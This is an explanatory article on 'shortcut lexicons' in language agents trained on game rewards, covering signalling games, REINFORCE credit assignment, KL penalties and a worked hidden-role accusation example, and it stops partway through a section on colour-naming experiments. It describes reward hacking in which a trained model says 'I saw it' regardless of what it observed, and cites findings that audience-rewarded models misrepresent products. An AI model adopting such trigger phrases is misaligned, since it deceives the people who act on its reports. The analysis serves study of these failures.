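# Shortcut vocabularies in language agents trained on game rewards: why scores can rise while communication stays poor

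## Speakers, listeners and the reward that trains them

A language agent is a computer program, now usually built on a large language model, that reads and writes text to reach a goal. Researchers often train such agents on communication games in which one agent has information that another must act on. The game gives a numerical reward that depends on how the action turns out, and training adjusts the agents to increase this reward. Because the reward depends on what the second agent does, and only indirectly on what the first one wrote, a trained agent can settle on a few words that reliably produce the rewarded response. Its score can then rise while its messages become less informative, less true or harder for anyone else to follow.

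The *speaker* is the agent that has the information and sends a message. The *listener* is the agent that receives the message and acts on it. The *task reward* is the number the game gives for an outcome, and *task success* is how often, or how well, the pair reaches the rewarded outcome.

### The Lewis signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest game of this kind in his 1969 book *Convention*. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) recounts one of his starting cases, Paul Revere's lantern code: one if by land, two if by sea. The lanterns don't resemble the routes they stand for. The code works because the person hanging the lanterns and the person watching for them follow matching rules, and the opposite code would have worked just as well.

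*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) describes the game formally. The world is in one of several states, each with some probability. The speaker observes the state and can only send a message. The listener observes the message but not the state, and chooses an act. A table of payoffs lists what each player earns for each pairing of state and act. In the simple cooperative version, both earn the same payoff, and they earn it when the act fits the state. The speaker's rule maps states to messages, and the listener's rule maps messages to acts. Learning or evolution changes these rules according to what they earn.

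A pair of rules is a Nash equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing its own rule alone. Revere's code is one, but so is a pair in which the speaker hangs one lantern every night and the listener ignores the lanterns and always prepares for a land attack. If the attack comes by land nineteen times in twenty, this second pair wins 95 percent of its rounds even though its messages carry no information.

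Messages can also be informative when the payoff is low. For Shea and colleagues, a message has informational content when it changes the probabilities of the states, which depends on the states and the speaker's rule but not on the listener. If the speaker uses a perfect lantern code and the listener always marches to the wrong place, the messages are fully informative and the payoff is the worst possible. So even in this tiny game, the payoff is a poor guide to the messages' informational content.

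### Discrimination and reconstruction

Most experiments with neural networks use one of two versions of the game. In the *discrimination game*, the listener has to pick the target out of a set that also contains wrong options, called distractors. In the *reconstruction game*, the listener gets no options and has to rebuild the target from the message. *ELCC* (2024), a collection of corpora from such experiments, compares the listener's job in the reconstruction game to that of the decoder in an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then restores it.

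In *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) prove that reconstruction games require inputs that share a message to be close together, while discrimination games do not. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022) had called the two settings "inherently similar". When there are fewer messages than inputs, some inputs have to share a message. In the 2024 paper's reconstruction game, the loss (the quantity that training tries to minimise) is the squared distance between the target and the listener's attempt. The listener's best attempt is the average of all the inputs that share the message, so the loss is low only if those inputs lie close together. In the discrimination game, the listener only has to rule out the candidates for which the speaker would have sent a different message. An optimal speaker can therefore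 use one message for unrelated inputs, such as a teapot, a giraffe and a motorway, as long as it spreads the inputs evenly over its messages. The proof assumes that distractors are drawn at random and that the listener can learn any codebook, an ability that real networks only approximate.

Reconstruction also has a weakness. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that the reconstruction loss compares the rebuilt target only with the true target. Because there are no competing targets, training never requires a message to rule out a false description that is close to the true one.

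In much of this research the agents start with meaningless symbols and have to invent a code, but language agents start with a human language such as English. Their situation is closer to the signalling game described in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, where messages already have conventional meanings, so researchers can check whether the words still have those meanings after training. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, built a game of this sort from 10,000 synthetic scenes with captions. The speaker and listener both see two pictures, but only the speaker knows which is the target. The listener reads the speaker's message and chooses a picture. The reward is +1 for a right choice and −1 for a wrong one.

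### How a reward trains a speaker

In the picture game, the experimenters know which picture is the target, so they can correct the listener directly, as in ordinary supervised learning. Nobody has marked which message the speaker should send, so it can learn only from the reward.

The standard tool for this is REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. The speaker samples a message, the game pays out, and the algorithm changes the speaker as follows:

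θ ← θ + α (r − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(wₜ | x, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

θ is the speaker's parameters, the numbers in its network that training can change, and α is the step size. The reward is r. The baseline b is usually an average of past or parallel rewards; subtracting it makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction. The speaker sees x, and wₜ is the t-th word of its message (strictly a token, which may be only part of a word). π(wₜ | x, w₁ … wₜ₋₁) is the probability the speaker gave that word, given x and the earlier words, and ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that would raise the logarithm of that probability fastest. Σₜ adds these changes over the message.

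The factor (r − b) does not depend on t, so the update pushes every word in a message with the same weight, upwards if the reward is above the baseline and downwards if it is below. Filler therefore gets as much credit as the word that decided the round. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that this also holds for GRPO, a popular descendant of REINFORCE that samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Because the reward arrives only at the end, the total still to come is r at every word, and the method subtracts the same baseline each time.

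Suppose the target is a red card. The speaker chooses "red" or "blue" as its first word and "please" or "now" as its second, each with even odds. A win earns a reward of 1 and a loss earns −1. If the pair wins 60 percent of such rounds, the average reward, which serves as the baseline, is 0.2. When the speaker sends "red please" and the listener picks the right card, the reward minus the baseline is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. An update with a step size of 0.5, applied to the raw scores from which the network computes its probabilities, raises the probabilities of both "red" and "please" from 50 to about 60 percent.

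If "please" makes no difference to the outcome, its credit averages to zero over many rounds. A win raises its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of choosing it) by 0.4 and a loss lowers them by 0.6, so with 60 percent wins and 40 percent losses the changes cancel. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that words with no causal part in the outcome receive updates that average to zero, leaving only noise. But if the pair wins 90 percent of the time after "red" and 30 percent after "blue", each round moves the log-odds towards "red" by 0.3 on average.

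After averaging, the update depends only on how a word affects the reward. The speaker becomes more likely to say "red" because the word gets the listener to pick the rewarded card. Whether the word is true of the card affects the update only through the listener's choice.

### The price of leaving the original language

A speaker that starts as a good language model can lose its English if nothing but the reward guides it. The usual safeguard is the *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) subtracts it from the reward. With m for the whole message, the speaker trains on

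R = r − β log [ π(m | x) / π₀(m | x) ]

where π₀ is the original model, kept unchanged for comparison, and β sets the price. If the trained speaker has become ten times as likely to write a message as the original model was, the logarithm is about 2.3, and the message loses 2.3β of its reward. The average of that logarithm over the speaker's own messages is the KL divergence.

How strongly the penalty restrains the speaker depends on β. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the best speaker under the penalty as the original model with each message's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the message's reward, and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. In a game that gives a reward of +1 or −1, the odds of a message that is sure to win against one that is sure to lose therefore grow by a factor of exp(2/β), which is about 7 when β is 1 and about 485 million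 when β is 0.1. With a small β, the penalty still discourages gibberish that the original model would almost never have written, but among the messages it might plausibly have written, the reward almost entirely determines which ones the speaker uses.

The penalty also doesn't directly measure whether a message is true. It depends on how probable the message was under the original model, so a false sentence that the model would readily have produced gets only a small penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several recent works that omit this KL term and report better performance.

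### Self-play, and partners that learn or stay frozen

The ideal listener for training would be a person, but few people will sit through as many rounds as a neural network needs. The agents therefore play with each other, which is called *self-play*. Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2023) use it in *Communication Drives the Emergence of Language Universals in Neural Agents*. Their speakers and listeners first learn a miniature language from correct examples, and then pairs of them talk to each other while REINFORCE trains them to communicate more successfully. In the second stage, the agents are free to change the grammar they learned, provided the partner still understands.

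The designer of such a training run has to decide whether the partner also learns. Lazaridou and colleagues tried both options. Their joint listener trained alongside the speaker, as is common in the field. Their fixed listener was a *frozen partner*, meaning its parameters did not change while the speaker trained. It had already learned to respond to human-written captions, which were chosen by a simple rule to share as few words as possible with the captions of the other picture. Because it had learned to interpret words from human captions, they expected it to be less prone to language drift, in which a trained agent's language moves away from the human language it began with.

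Some algebra from Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, shows why a learning listener offers no such anchor. For a given speaker in a reconstruction game, the best possible listener hears m and assigns to each object x the probability

ρ*(x | m) = p(x) π(m | x) / Σₓ′ p(x′) π(m | x′)

where p(x) is how often the object turns up. This is Bayes' rule, and English appears nowhere in it. If the speaker takes to writing "dog" for every car and for nothing else, then "car" becomes the correct reading of "dog", and a listener that keeps learning will move towards it.

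Rita and colleagues also split the pair's loss into two parts: the uncertainty about the object that remains even for the best possible listener, and the distance between that listener and the actual one. A speaker can reduce the total by being less ambiguous or by using messages that its current partner already handles well. In the second case, if the listener also adjusts to the speaker, the process is called *co-adaptation*, and the messages may come to work mainly between those two agents.

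Freezing the listener stops it from adapting, but the speaker still adapts to the listener's responses to each word, including its mistakes.

### A pair that wins more and tells a reader less

At the start of training in the picture game, the speaker might write plain captions such as "a girl holding a kite". The listener, still unskilled, might pick the right picture 80 percent of the time. A person with no experience of either agent, given the same captions and pictures, would almost always pick the right one.

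The pair then trains together on the reward, which it can earn through a shortcut. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, note that agents could tell two pictures apart by comparing something as crude as their brightness, with perhaps only two symbols. Suppose the speaker learns to write "sky" when the target is the brighter picture and "grass" when it is the darker one, and the listener learns to choose accordingly. They win 99 percent of their rounds, but when the person reads "sky" and sees two pictures of kitchens, they have to guess which one is the target.

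## What a shortcut lexicon is, and what it is not

The speaker that writes "sky" for the brighter picture and "grass" for the darker one has found a shortcut, but its words still depend on what it sees. Anyone who learned the rule could use its messages to find the target. A trained speaker can also come to use a few words whatever it sees, because those words get the response that the game rewards. "Shortcut lexicon" is a descriptive label for such a set of words, not an established term. A speaker has a *shortcut lexicon* when three conditions hold:

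1. Training has made a few words or fixed phrases much more frequent in its messages.
2. Whether the listener gives the rewarded response depends mainly on whether one of these words is present.
3. The speaker uses them largely regardless of what it has observed.

A word or phrase whose presence alone moves the listener strongly towards one response is a *trigger word*.

Suppose a language model plays a hidden-role game, in which the players talk and then vote on which of them is secretly working against the rest. The model earns a reward when the others vote out the player it accuses. Training raises the share of its accusations that contain the phrase "I saw it" from 5 to 70 percent. The others vote with the model 80 percent of the time when they read "I saw it, Red did it", but only 35 percent when an experimenter deletes "I saw it". The trained model writes the phrase in 72 percent of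 the accusations it makes after witnessing something and in 68 percent of those it makes after witnessing nothing. If the two situations are equally common, reading the phrase raises the probability that the model witnessed something from 50 to about 51 percent.

The first two conditions also hold in a lot of good communication. In a card game, the speaker may come to say "red" very often, and the listener may respond to that word alone, but this is harmless as long as the speaker says it only when the card is red. The third condition rules out such cases.

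A shortcut lexicon can raise the score only in some games. If two pictures are equally likely to be the target, words that don't depend on the target can't help the listener choose correctly more than half the time. In the hidden-role game, by contrast, a vote against the accused player benefits the model whether or not it saw anything, so the same phrase is useful in every round.

All three conditions are matters of degree, and no percentage defines when a speaker has a shortcut lexicon. Checking the third requires knowing what the speaker observed, which experimenters who run a game usually know but an ordinary reader of the messages doesn't.

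### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Researchers usually call changes in a trained agent's English "language drift", which is not always a fault. Brandizzi (2023) points out in *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, a review of the field, that human languages also drift as their speakers adapt to one another.

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguished three kinds of drift in a picture game where speakers learned from both captions and rewards. *Structural drift* is a loss of fluency and grammar. One speaker, trained on the reward without a KL penalty, produced a message that began "it is camping camping" and kept repeating "camping". The researchers measured structural drift by calculating each message's probability under a language model that was not given the picture.

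In *semantic drift*, the message no longer fits the target when its words are read in their ordinary sense. One speaker, for example, used "tree" for the ground. Semantic drift is measured by the probability that a captioning model assigns to the message, given the target picture.

*Pragmatic drift* is a difference between how a person interprets a message and the interpretation the speaker relies on. Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether it could occur on its own by having a speaker choose among captions that people had written for the target picture, so its messages were always fluent and accurate. In one round it sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess, but the listener trained with the speaker chose correctly. The researchers suggest that the pair had come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, such as a yellow hat or a darker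 picture. They roughly measure pragmatic drift as the trained listener's success rate minus the human listener's.

A shortcut lexicon can involve any of these kinds of drift, or none of them. "I saw it, Red did it" is fluent English. If the model saw nothing, the sentence is false and counts as semantic drift, but in some rounds it will happen to be true. There may be no pragmatic drift either, because the ordinary meaning of "I saw it" is what persuades people to vote against Red. If the trained listener had instead learned to vote against any player mentioned alongside the word "banana", a human listener would not understand the signal, and the pragmatic measure would show a gap.

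The measures can miss a shortcut lexicon because they assess only the messages the speaker sent, while the third condition also concerns what it would have sent if it had observed something else. Even in the picture game, the structural and semantic measures ignore the other picture, so "Mike has a hat" can score well on both even though it doesn't help a person tell which picture is the target.

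### Conventions, jargon and invented codes

People who refer to the same things repeatedly also end up relying on a few words. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019) studied this in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* using tangrams, which are abstract figures made from geometric shapes. They analysed 83 pairs who communicated by text chat. Both partners saw the same twelve figures, and the speaker described a target for the listener to click. Each figure was the target six times, and both players found out after every click whether it was right.

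The descriptions became much shorter as the game went on. In an experiment from the 1960s that Hawkins and colleagues recount, "the one that looks like an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" eventually became "martini". In their own data, speakers cut more words after the listener had chosen correctly than after a mistake. During the first pass through the figures, 75 percent of listeners sent at least one message, often a question, but only 4 percent did so during the last.

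Speakers tended to keep the words that distinguished the figures from one another. The researchers called a word distinctive if the speaker had at first used it for few of the twelve figures. The most distinctive word in a first description was still in use at the end 24 to 31 percent of the time, compared with about 3 to 7 percent for a word picked at random.

An efficient convention of this kind fails the third condition for a shortcut lexicon, because the speaker says "martini" for one figure and something else for the other eleven. It can still look like a shortcut lexicon, since a few words dominate and the listener responds to a single one. Hawkins and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which labels that a pair had developed did not carry over to a new listener. A message may therefore belong to a good convention even if it fails with a new partner, whereas "I saw it" may work on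 any number of strangers.

Jargon also confuses outsiders, but a whole community shares it. A doctor who writes "tachycardic" may confuse the patient, but any other doctor will understand that the heart is beating fast. Doctors still choose the word based on the patient's pulse, so frequent use of it is not a sign of a shortcut lexicon.

A code that agents invent from nothing is even harder for outsiders to understand. Lazaridou and colleagues trained one such speaker, which started without any English and had 100 symbols to combine. On the harder pairs of pictures, the listener trained with it chose the target 98 percent of the time, while people chose it 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. To score that high, the trained listener must have received messages that depended heavily on the target, so the messages were informative even though people could not understand them. There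 was also no original language to compare with, so no words could be said to have become more frequent.

### Long messages from untrained agents

Three experiments from 2026 had language models that can interpret images play similar games. The models weren't trained on the games, so a game reward can't explain their behaviour, and they can't have a shortcut lexicon as defined here. But the results do show that a message's length is a poor guide to its quality.

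*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 pairs of agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5, with 42 human pairs from an existing collection of recorded games. The agents played 905 rounds and the humans 3,288. In each round, the speaker described one of twenty tangram pieces on a board. After a right guess, the pair earned one point and swapped roles. After a wrong guess, they lost two points. Because the agents could not click, each piece carried a two-letter tag that the listener used to report its choice. The session ended if the speaker mentioned the tag.

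The agents succeeded in 95.03 percent of rounds and the humans in 99.79 percent, but the humans shortened their descriptions much more. From the first mention of a piece to the second, human descriptions fell from about 29 words to 15, a drop of 47.3 percent, while the agents' fell from about 72 words to 69, a drop of 3.6 percent. A human might settle on "the batman", while an agent would again describe a lime-green crown with three prongs on a wide, low rectangle.

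Partners who share a history should share more wording than strangers do. To test this, Wang and colleagues made artificial pairs by combining rounds from two different pairs that had described the same figure at about the same stage of the game. Among humans, the odds that a turn contained an expression common to both players were 6.85 times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. Among agents, the ratio was 1.26, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.61, so there was no clear difference between real and artificial pairs.

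The agents' wording therefore seems to come mostly from the vocabulary GPT-5 uses for any such figure. But the measure was unlikely to show otherwise, because agents wrote about 59 tokens per turn, compared with about 7 for humans, and some overlap is almost inevitable in messages that long. Around 98 percent of the agents' turns contained a shared expression in both the real and artificial pairs. The agents also had less opportunity to form labels. All their sessions ended early because someone mentioned a tag, and a piece that came up at all was the target 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 times for humans.

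Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* that long descriptions did not keep accuracy high. They used pictures of twelve baskets, which have no obvious names, and tested 89 pairs: 32 with two humans, 18 with two AI agents, 22 with a human speaker and an AI listener, and 17 with an AI speaker and a human listener. The AI player was GPT-5.2 with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. In each of four rounds, the speaker described all the baskets in a new order and the listener arranged them to match.

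Human pairs' accuracy rose from 80 percent to over 90 percent while they used fewer and fewer words. One pair ended up calling a basket the "scary rodent". AI pairs' accuracy fell from 92.2 percent to 76.6 percent. They began with about three times as many words as the humans and did not use fewer over time, although their instructions asked them to be concise. With an AI speaker and a human listener, accuracy started at about 85 percent and dropped by roughly 15 points per round. The AI speaker sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, and in later rounds it kept adding new details about baskets it had already described successfully.

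Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, found that AI pairs could improve a great deal. Each pair in their experiment had ten tangrams and 50 rounds, swapped roles every round and got feedback after every choice. GPT-5 pairs went from 56 percent accuracy in the first ten rounds to 99 percent by rounds 31 to 40, but their average description shortened only from 58 words to 56. Human pairs went from 81 to 93 percent and from 20 words to 6. Mixed pairs also improved, but ended at only about 70 percent, with messages of around 30 words.

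Several differences between the experiments could explain why AI pairs improved in one and got worse in the other. Jones and colleagues gave feedback after each figure and let GPT-5 do a little reasoning, while Zeng and colleagues kept the roles fixed and turned reasoning off. In follow-up runs with reasoning turned on, Zeng and colleagues found 92 to 100 percent accuracy in the last round, but they ran each setting at most twice, so this is only tentative evidence.

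There is also some tension between the two tangram experiments. Jones and colleagues argue that their AI pairs formed real conventions, since the same model did poorly when it first described the figures to another copy of itself. But they did not compare real pairs with artificial ones, and separate pairs of GPT-5 might have arrived at much the same wording. Improvement within a pair shows that something in the earlier rounds helped, but not that the descriptions were specific to that pair.

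Shorter messages did not solve the problem either. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to be brief, to shorten its descriptions as the game went on and to compare the figures to familiar things. The mixed pairs' messages became as short as those of human pairs, but the mixed pairs were still significantly less accurate. Short labels also emerged among artificial speakers when *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trained them on both success and the cost of their messages.

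### Reward hacking and shortcut learning

*Reward hacking* is much broader than the use of trigger words, since it covers any way of earning a high reward without doing what the designer wanted, such as editing tests to pass them. A shortcut lexicon is an instance of reward hacking if the designer wanted honest, informative messages but rewarded only votes. If the designer wanted only votes, the training worked as intended, though the messages are still poor.

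*Shortcut learning* usually refers to a classifier relying on a feature that happens to correlate with the right answer in its training data. An image classifier might label a picture "cow" because there is grass in it. A listener that votes against anyone accused with the phrase "I saw it" has learned a similar shortcut. But the game also rewards the speaker for adding the phrase, whereas people don't normally add grass to photographs to get the label "cow". A shortcut lexicon therefore needs both a listener that relies on a crude cue and a speaker that has learned to supply it.

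### Hard cases

"Fire" is a very strong trigger word because people who hear it head for the exit without waiting for the rest of the sentence. Someone who shouts it whenever a queue is too long meets the third condition, but someone who shouts it only when a building is burning does not, because their use of the word depends on the fire. The definition concerns a habit, so an observer can't tell from a single shout which kind of speaker it came from. The observer would need to know what the person shouts on other days, including days without a fire.

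A one-word message can also be complete. If only the target picture shows a giraffe, "giraffe" identifies it for both the trained listener and a stranger. Even if giraffes come up so often that the word appears in most of the speaker's messages, it is not part of a shortcut lexicon as long as the speaker uses it only for giraffes.

The definition excludes a reasoning model that gives ordinary words private meanings while working through a problem with no separate listener. A person who reads its reasoning may still misunderstand it.

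The most awkward case is an accusation that names the right culprit but invents the evidence. Suppose the model works out from earlier votes that Red is guilty, writes "I saw it, Red did it" although it saw nothing, and the others vote Red out. The name "Red" depends on what the model observed and gives the other players useful information, while "I saw it" does neither. One such message is a lie that supports a correct conclusion. But if the model adds "I saw it" to most of its accusations, whatever it has seen, the phrase belongs to a shortcut lexicon even if every vote removes a guilty player. The other players can no longer use it to tell an eyewitness report from a deduction or a guess.

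## Why a task reward favours trigger words

A speaker can empty a phrase such as "I saw it" of meaning even when it shares its reward with the listener and has nothing to gain from misleading it. The argument rests on four premises:

1. The task reward depends on the message only through what the listener does.
2. Some words move the listener far more than others.
3. Training reinforces whatever appeared in messages that earned a high reward.
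4. Nothing in the reward pays for truth, detail or intelligibility to outsiders.

If all four premises hold, training pushes the speaker towards words that influence what the listener does, whether or not those words fit what the speaker has observed. The first premise is true by design in the games described so far, though a designer can make it false by rewarding some property of the message itself. The other three are open to objections, each of which is correct in some games.

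### "I saw" and "I suspect"

Suppose the speaker and the listener are on the same team in a simplified version of the hidden-role game Among Us. In each round, the speaker accuses a suspect and the listener decides whether to eject that suspect. Both receive a reward of +1 if the listener ejects a guilty player, −1 if the listener ejects an innocent player, and 0 if the listener ejects nobody.

The speaker has strong evidence half the time and weak evidence the other half. Its suspect is guilty in 90 percent of the cases with strong evidence and 60 percent of those with weak evidence. It can begin the accusation with "I saw" or "I suspect". The listener ejects the suspect with probability 0.9 after "I saw" and 0.4 after "I suspect".

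An ejection on strong evidence is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, and an ejection on weak evidence is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the speaker says "I saw" when the evidence is strong and "I suspect" when it is weak, the pair earns an average of

½ × 0.9 × 0.8 + ½ × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.40

per round. If the speaker always says "I saw", the pair earns

½ × 0.9 × 0.8 + ½ × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.45.

The score has gone up by an eighth. But the first speaker's choice of phrase showed exactly how strong the evidence was, which is 1 bit of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The second speaker's choice of phrase carries 0 bits because it doesn't depend on what the speaker observed. When it says "I saw", the suspect is guilty 75 percent of the time.

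### Whether the listener learns to discount the phrase

A frozen partner can't learn to discount the phrase "I saw", however often it hears it, and a listener that learns has no reason to discount it here. Ejecting a suspect who is guilty 75 percent of the time gives an average reward of 0.50, so the listener does best by ejecting the suspect every time. Learning therefore makes it follow the phrase more often, which raises the pair's average reward to 0.50 once it always does so.

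The task reward also gives neither agent a reason to restore the distinction. Once the listener ejects the suspect after either phrase, a speaker that goes back to matching its words to the evidence still earns 0.50. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the general problem for models trained on a reward of 1 or 0. Any distribution over the winning outputs earns the same reward, so a model that always repeats one winning answer scores as well as one that uses them all, and REINFORCE has no mechanism for preferring either.

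When the two agents share a reward in a game like this one, a listener that learned to resist the phrase would lose reward. The speaker gains from exaggerating weak evidence only if an ejection on weak evidence raises their expected reward. An ejection on strong evidence would then raise it too, so the listener does better on average by acting on the phrase.

The objection is much stronger when the agents' interests conflict. Suppose the speaker is secretly the culprit, earns a reward for any ejection, and makes accusations that are right only 30 percent of the time. Each ejection then lowers the listener's reward by 0.4 on average, and a listener that learns will stop following "I saw". The phrase stops being a trigger word, but it doesn't become informative again. The listener also ignores honest eyewitnesses who use it, and the culprit can look for another phrase that the listener still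 follows.

### What the update reinforces

When the evidence is weak, "I saw" earns an average of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and "I suspect" earns 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the update still favours "I saw". When the evidence is strong, the gap is four times as large, 0.72 against 0.32. A speaker that starts by using both phrases at random will therefore learn to say "I saw" faster on strong evidence than on weak. Its words can become more informative early in training, then lose that information as it learns to say "I saw" on weak evidence too.

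*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows how close this kind of training is to imitation. The paper studies a small network that learned to find paths through a graph. If a correct path gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0 and there is no KL penalty, the training loss is the same as in supervised training on the model's own correct paths. Wrong paths don't contribute to the loss because their weight is zero.

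The accusation game works the same way if a correct ejection earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. When the evidence is weak, 54 percent of rounds with "I saw" end in a correct ejection, compared with 24 percent of those with "I suspect". If the speaker starts by using the phrases equally often, "I saw" appears in 69 percent of its winning messages. A speaker that repeatedly played and copied its winning messages exactly would use "I saw" 84 percent of the time after the second round of copying and 92 percent after the third, even though nothing in this procedure compares the phrase with what the speaker saw.

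The network in the path-finding experiment also kept losing variety after it had reached 100 percent accuracy on its training problems, so rising accuracy on those problems can't explain the later decline.

A speaker can only earn a reward for messages it happens to send, which gives an advantage to phrases it already uses often. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested this in a simulation with 30,715 possible tokens and starting probabilities from a real translation model. In one version, every token earned the same reward of 1, so there was nothing to learn. A single REINFORCE step still tended to increase the total probability of the ten likeliest tokens. (Subtracting a baseline of 1 would have cancelled the update in this artificial case.)

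In another version, the best token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were most likely at the start earned 1, and the rest earned nothing. The best token became the most likely within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. A phrase the original model used fairly often is therefore more likely to become a trigger word than a rare phrase that would work better.

This advantage doesn't explain everything that training achieves. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) found that translation quality could improve without probability becoming correspondingly more concentrated on the most likely tokens. In the accusation game, both phrases can be common from the start, and the difference in reward is enough to favour "I saw".

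### How firmly the KL penalty holds the language in place

The KL penalty keeps the drift towards "I saw" small only if it is strong relative to the difference in reward. Under a penalty of strength β, the best speaker multiplies the original model's odds of choosing one phrase over another by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between the two phrases' average rewards. When the evidence is weak, the gap is 0.10. If the original model said "I saw" in 5 percent of these cases, the best speaker says it in 5.5 percent when β is 1, 12.5 percent when β is 0.1 and 99.9 percent when β is 0.01.

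A strong penalty therefore keeps the language stable, but it also slows useful changes. Wang and Shen's team found that the penalty preserved variety but somewhat reduced accuracy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) that with a weak penalty the loss of variety is built into the objective, so even an algorithm that finds the exact optimum will concentrate on whichever outputs earn slightly more reward.

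The penalty also has one advantage over the reward, which follows from the same mathematics. If two outputs earn equal rewards, the best speaker under any positive penalty keeps the ratio of their original probabilities. Once the listener ejects the suspect after either phrase, both phrases earn the same reward, so the best speaker uses them as the original model did. If the original model chose between them according to the evidence, the penalty would restore that distinction, which the reward alone leaves to chance.

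Dymetman points out that a network usually can't represent the best distribution exactly, so training has to select among imperfect ones. He illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of them correct. One candidate distribution is correct 93 percent of the time and keeps the correct answers close to their proportions in the original model. Another is correct 98 percent of the time but puts 88 percent of its probability on a single answer. When the penalty weight β is below about 0.06, his formula scores the second candidate higher, even though it loses most of the variety for a five-point gain in accuracy.

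A more drastic failure can occur when the reward contains errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are too common, some policies can earn arbitrarily high rewards despite the penalty while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they measured did not appear to have such errors. This particular failure cannot occur in a game where the maximum reward is +1.

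### When detail helps to win

The strength of the evidence was useless to the listener only because the penalty for a wrong ejection was small. If the penalty were 3 instead of 1 and the listener behaved as before, an ejection on strong evidence would be worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and one on weak evidence would be worth 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. A speaker that matches its phrase to the evidence would earn 0.15, and one that always says "I saw" would earn 0. The same update that favoured "I saw" would then favour "I suspect" when the evidence is weak.

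The table adds what each speaker could earn with the best possible listener for its messages.

| Speaker | Cost of a wrong ejection | Information about evidence | Reward with the original listener | Reward with the best listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches phrase to evidence | 1 | 1 bit | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Always says "I saw" | 1 | 0 bits | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Matches phrase to evidence | 3 | 1 bit | 0.15 | 0.30 |
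| Always says "I saw" | 3 | 0 bits | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty for a wrong ejection is c, the listener should eject a suspect only when the probability of guilt is above c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50 percent when c is 1 and 75 percent when c is 3. Knowing whether the evidence is strong or weak helps the listener only if the threshold lies between 60 and 90 percent, which means c must be between 1.5 and 9. The listener should always eject the suspect when c is below that range and never when c is above it. Agents therefore earn reward only for information that changes the best action in the training game.

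In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages*, Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues (2019) measured how much information trained agents send when they invent their own code. In every version of the game, the speaker saw a full eight-bit number, and the listener, who already knew some of the bits, had to produce the whole number. In successful runs, the messages carried only slightly more information than the listener was missing, and they carried more when the listener knew fewer bits.

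The exception was the version in which the listener already had all eight bits. The speaker's messages still carried considerable information, but the listener did not use it, since shuffling the messages made no difference to its performance. Useless information can therefore remain when nothing in training acts to remove it. In the accusation game, a speaker whose listener always ejects the suspect might likewise keep the distinction between its phrases, but only by chance or because of a KL penalty.

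A reward can favour detailed messages without favouring true ones. In the version where a wrong ejection carries a penalty of 3, a speaker that deduced who the culprit was without seeing anything still scores best by saying "I saw", because the listener treats the phrase as a sign of strong evidence. A pair that swapped the meanings of the two phrases could also earn the full 0.30, although any other English speaker would misunderstand them.

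In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for false claims in sales pitches by models trained on the responses of a simulated audience. When the audience members were described by biographies, Qwen3-8B's misrepresentation rose by 57 percent under one training method and 40 percent under another. For Llama-3.1-8B, the increases were 6 and 14 percent. With demographic profiles instead of biographies, Qwen3-8B's increases were 9 and 6 percent. Each setting had three runs, and the untrained models' results varied by 15 to 22 percent between runs, so only the 57 and 40 percent increases are clearly larger than this variation.

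### A richer vocabulary with drifting meanings

If a speaker is rewarded for useful detail, its vocabulary should grow when the game requires finer distinctions. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2025) found in *NeLLCom-Lex* that this can happen, but the words also drifted from their English meanings.

Their speakers saw a target colour and two distractors and named the target with a single word. They first learned English colour names from about 12,400 rounds of a game between people. Speaker and listener then trained together with REINFORCE, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the listener gave to the target. The researchers repeated each experiment ten times.

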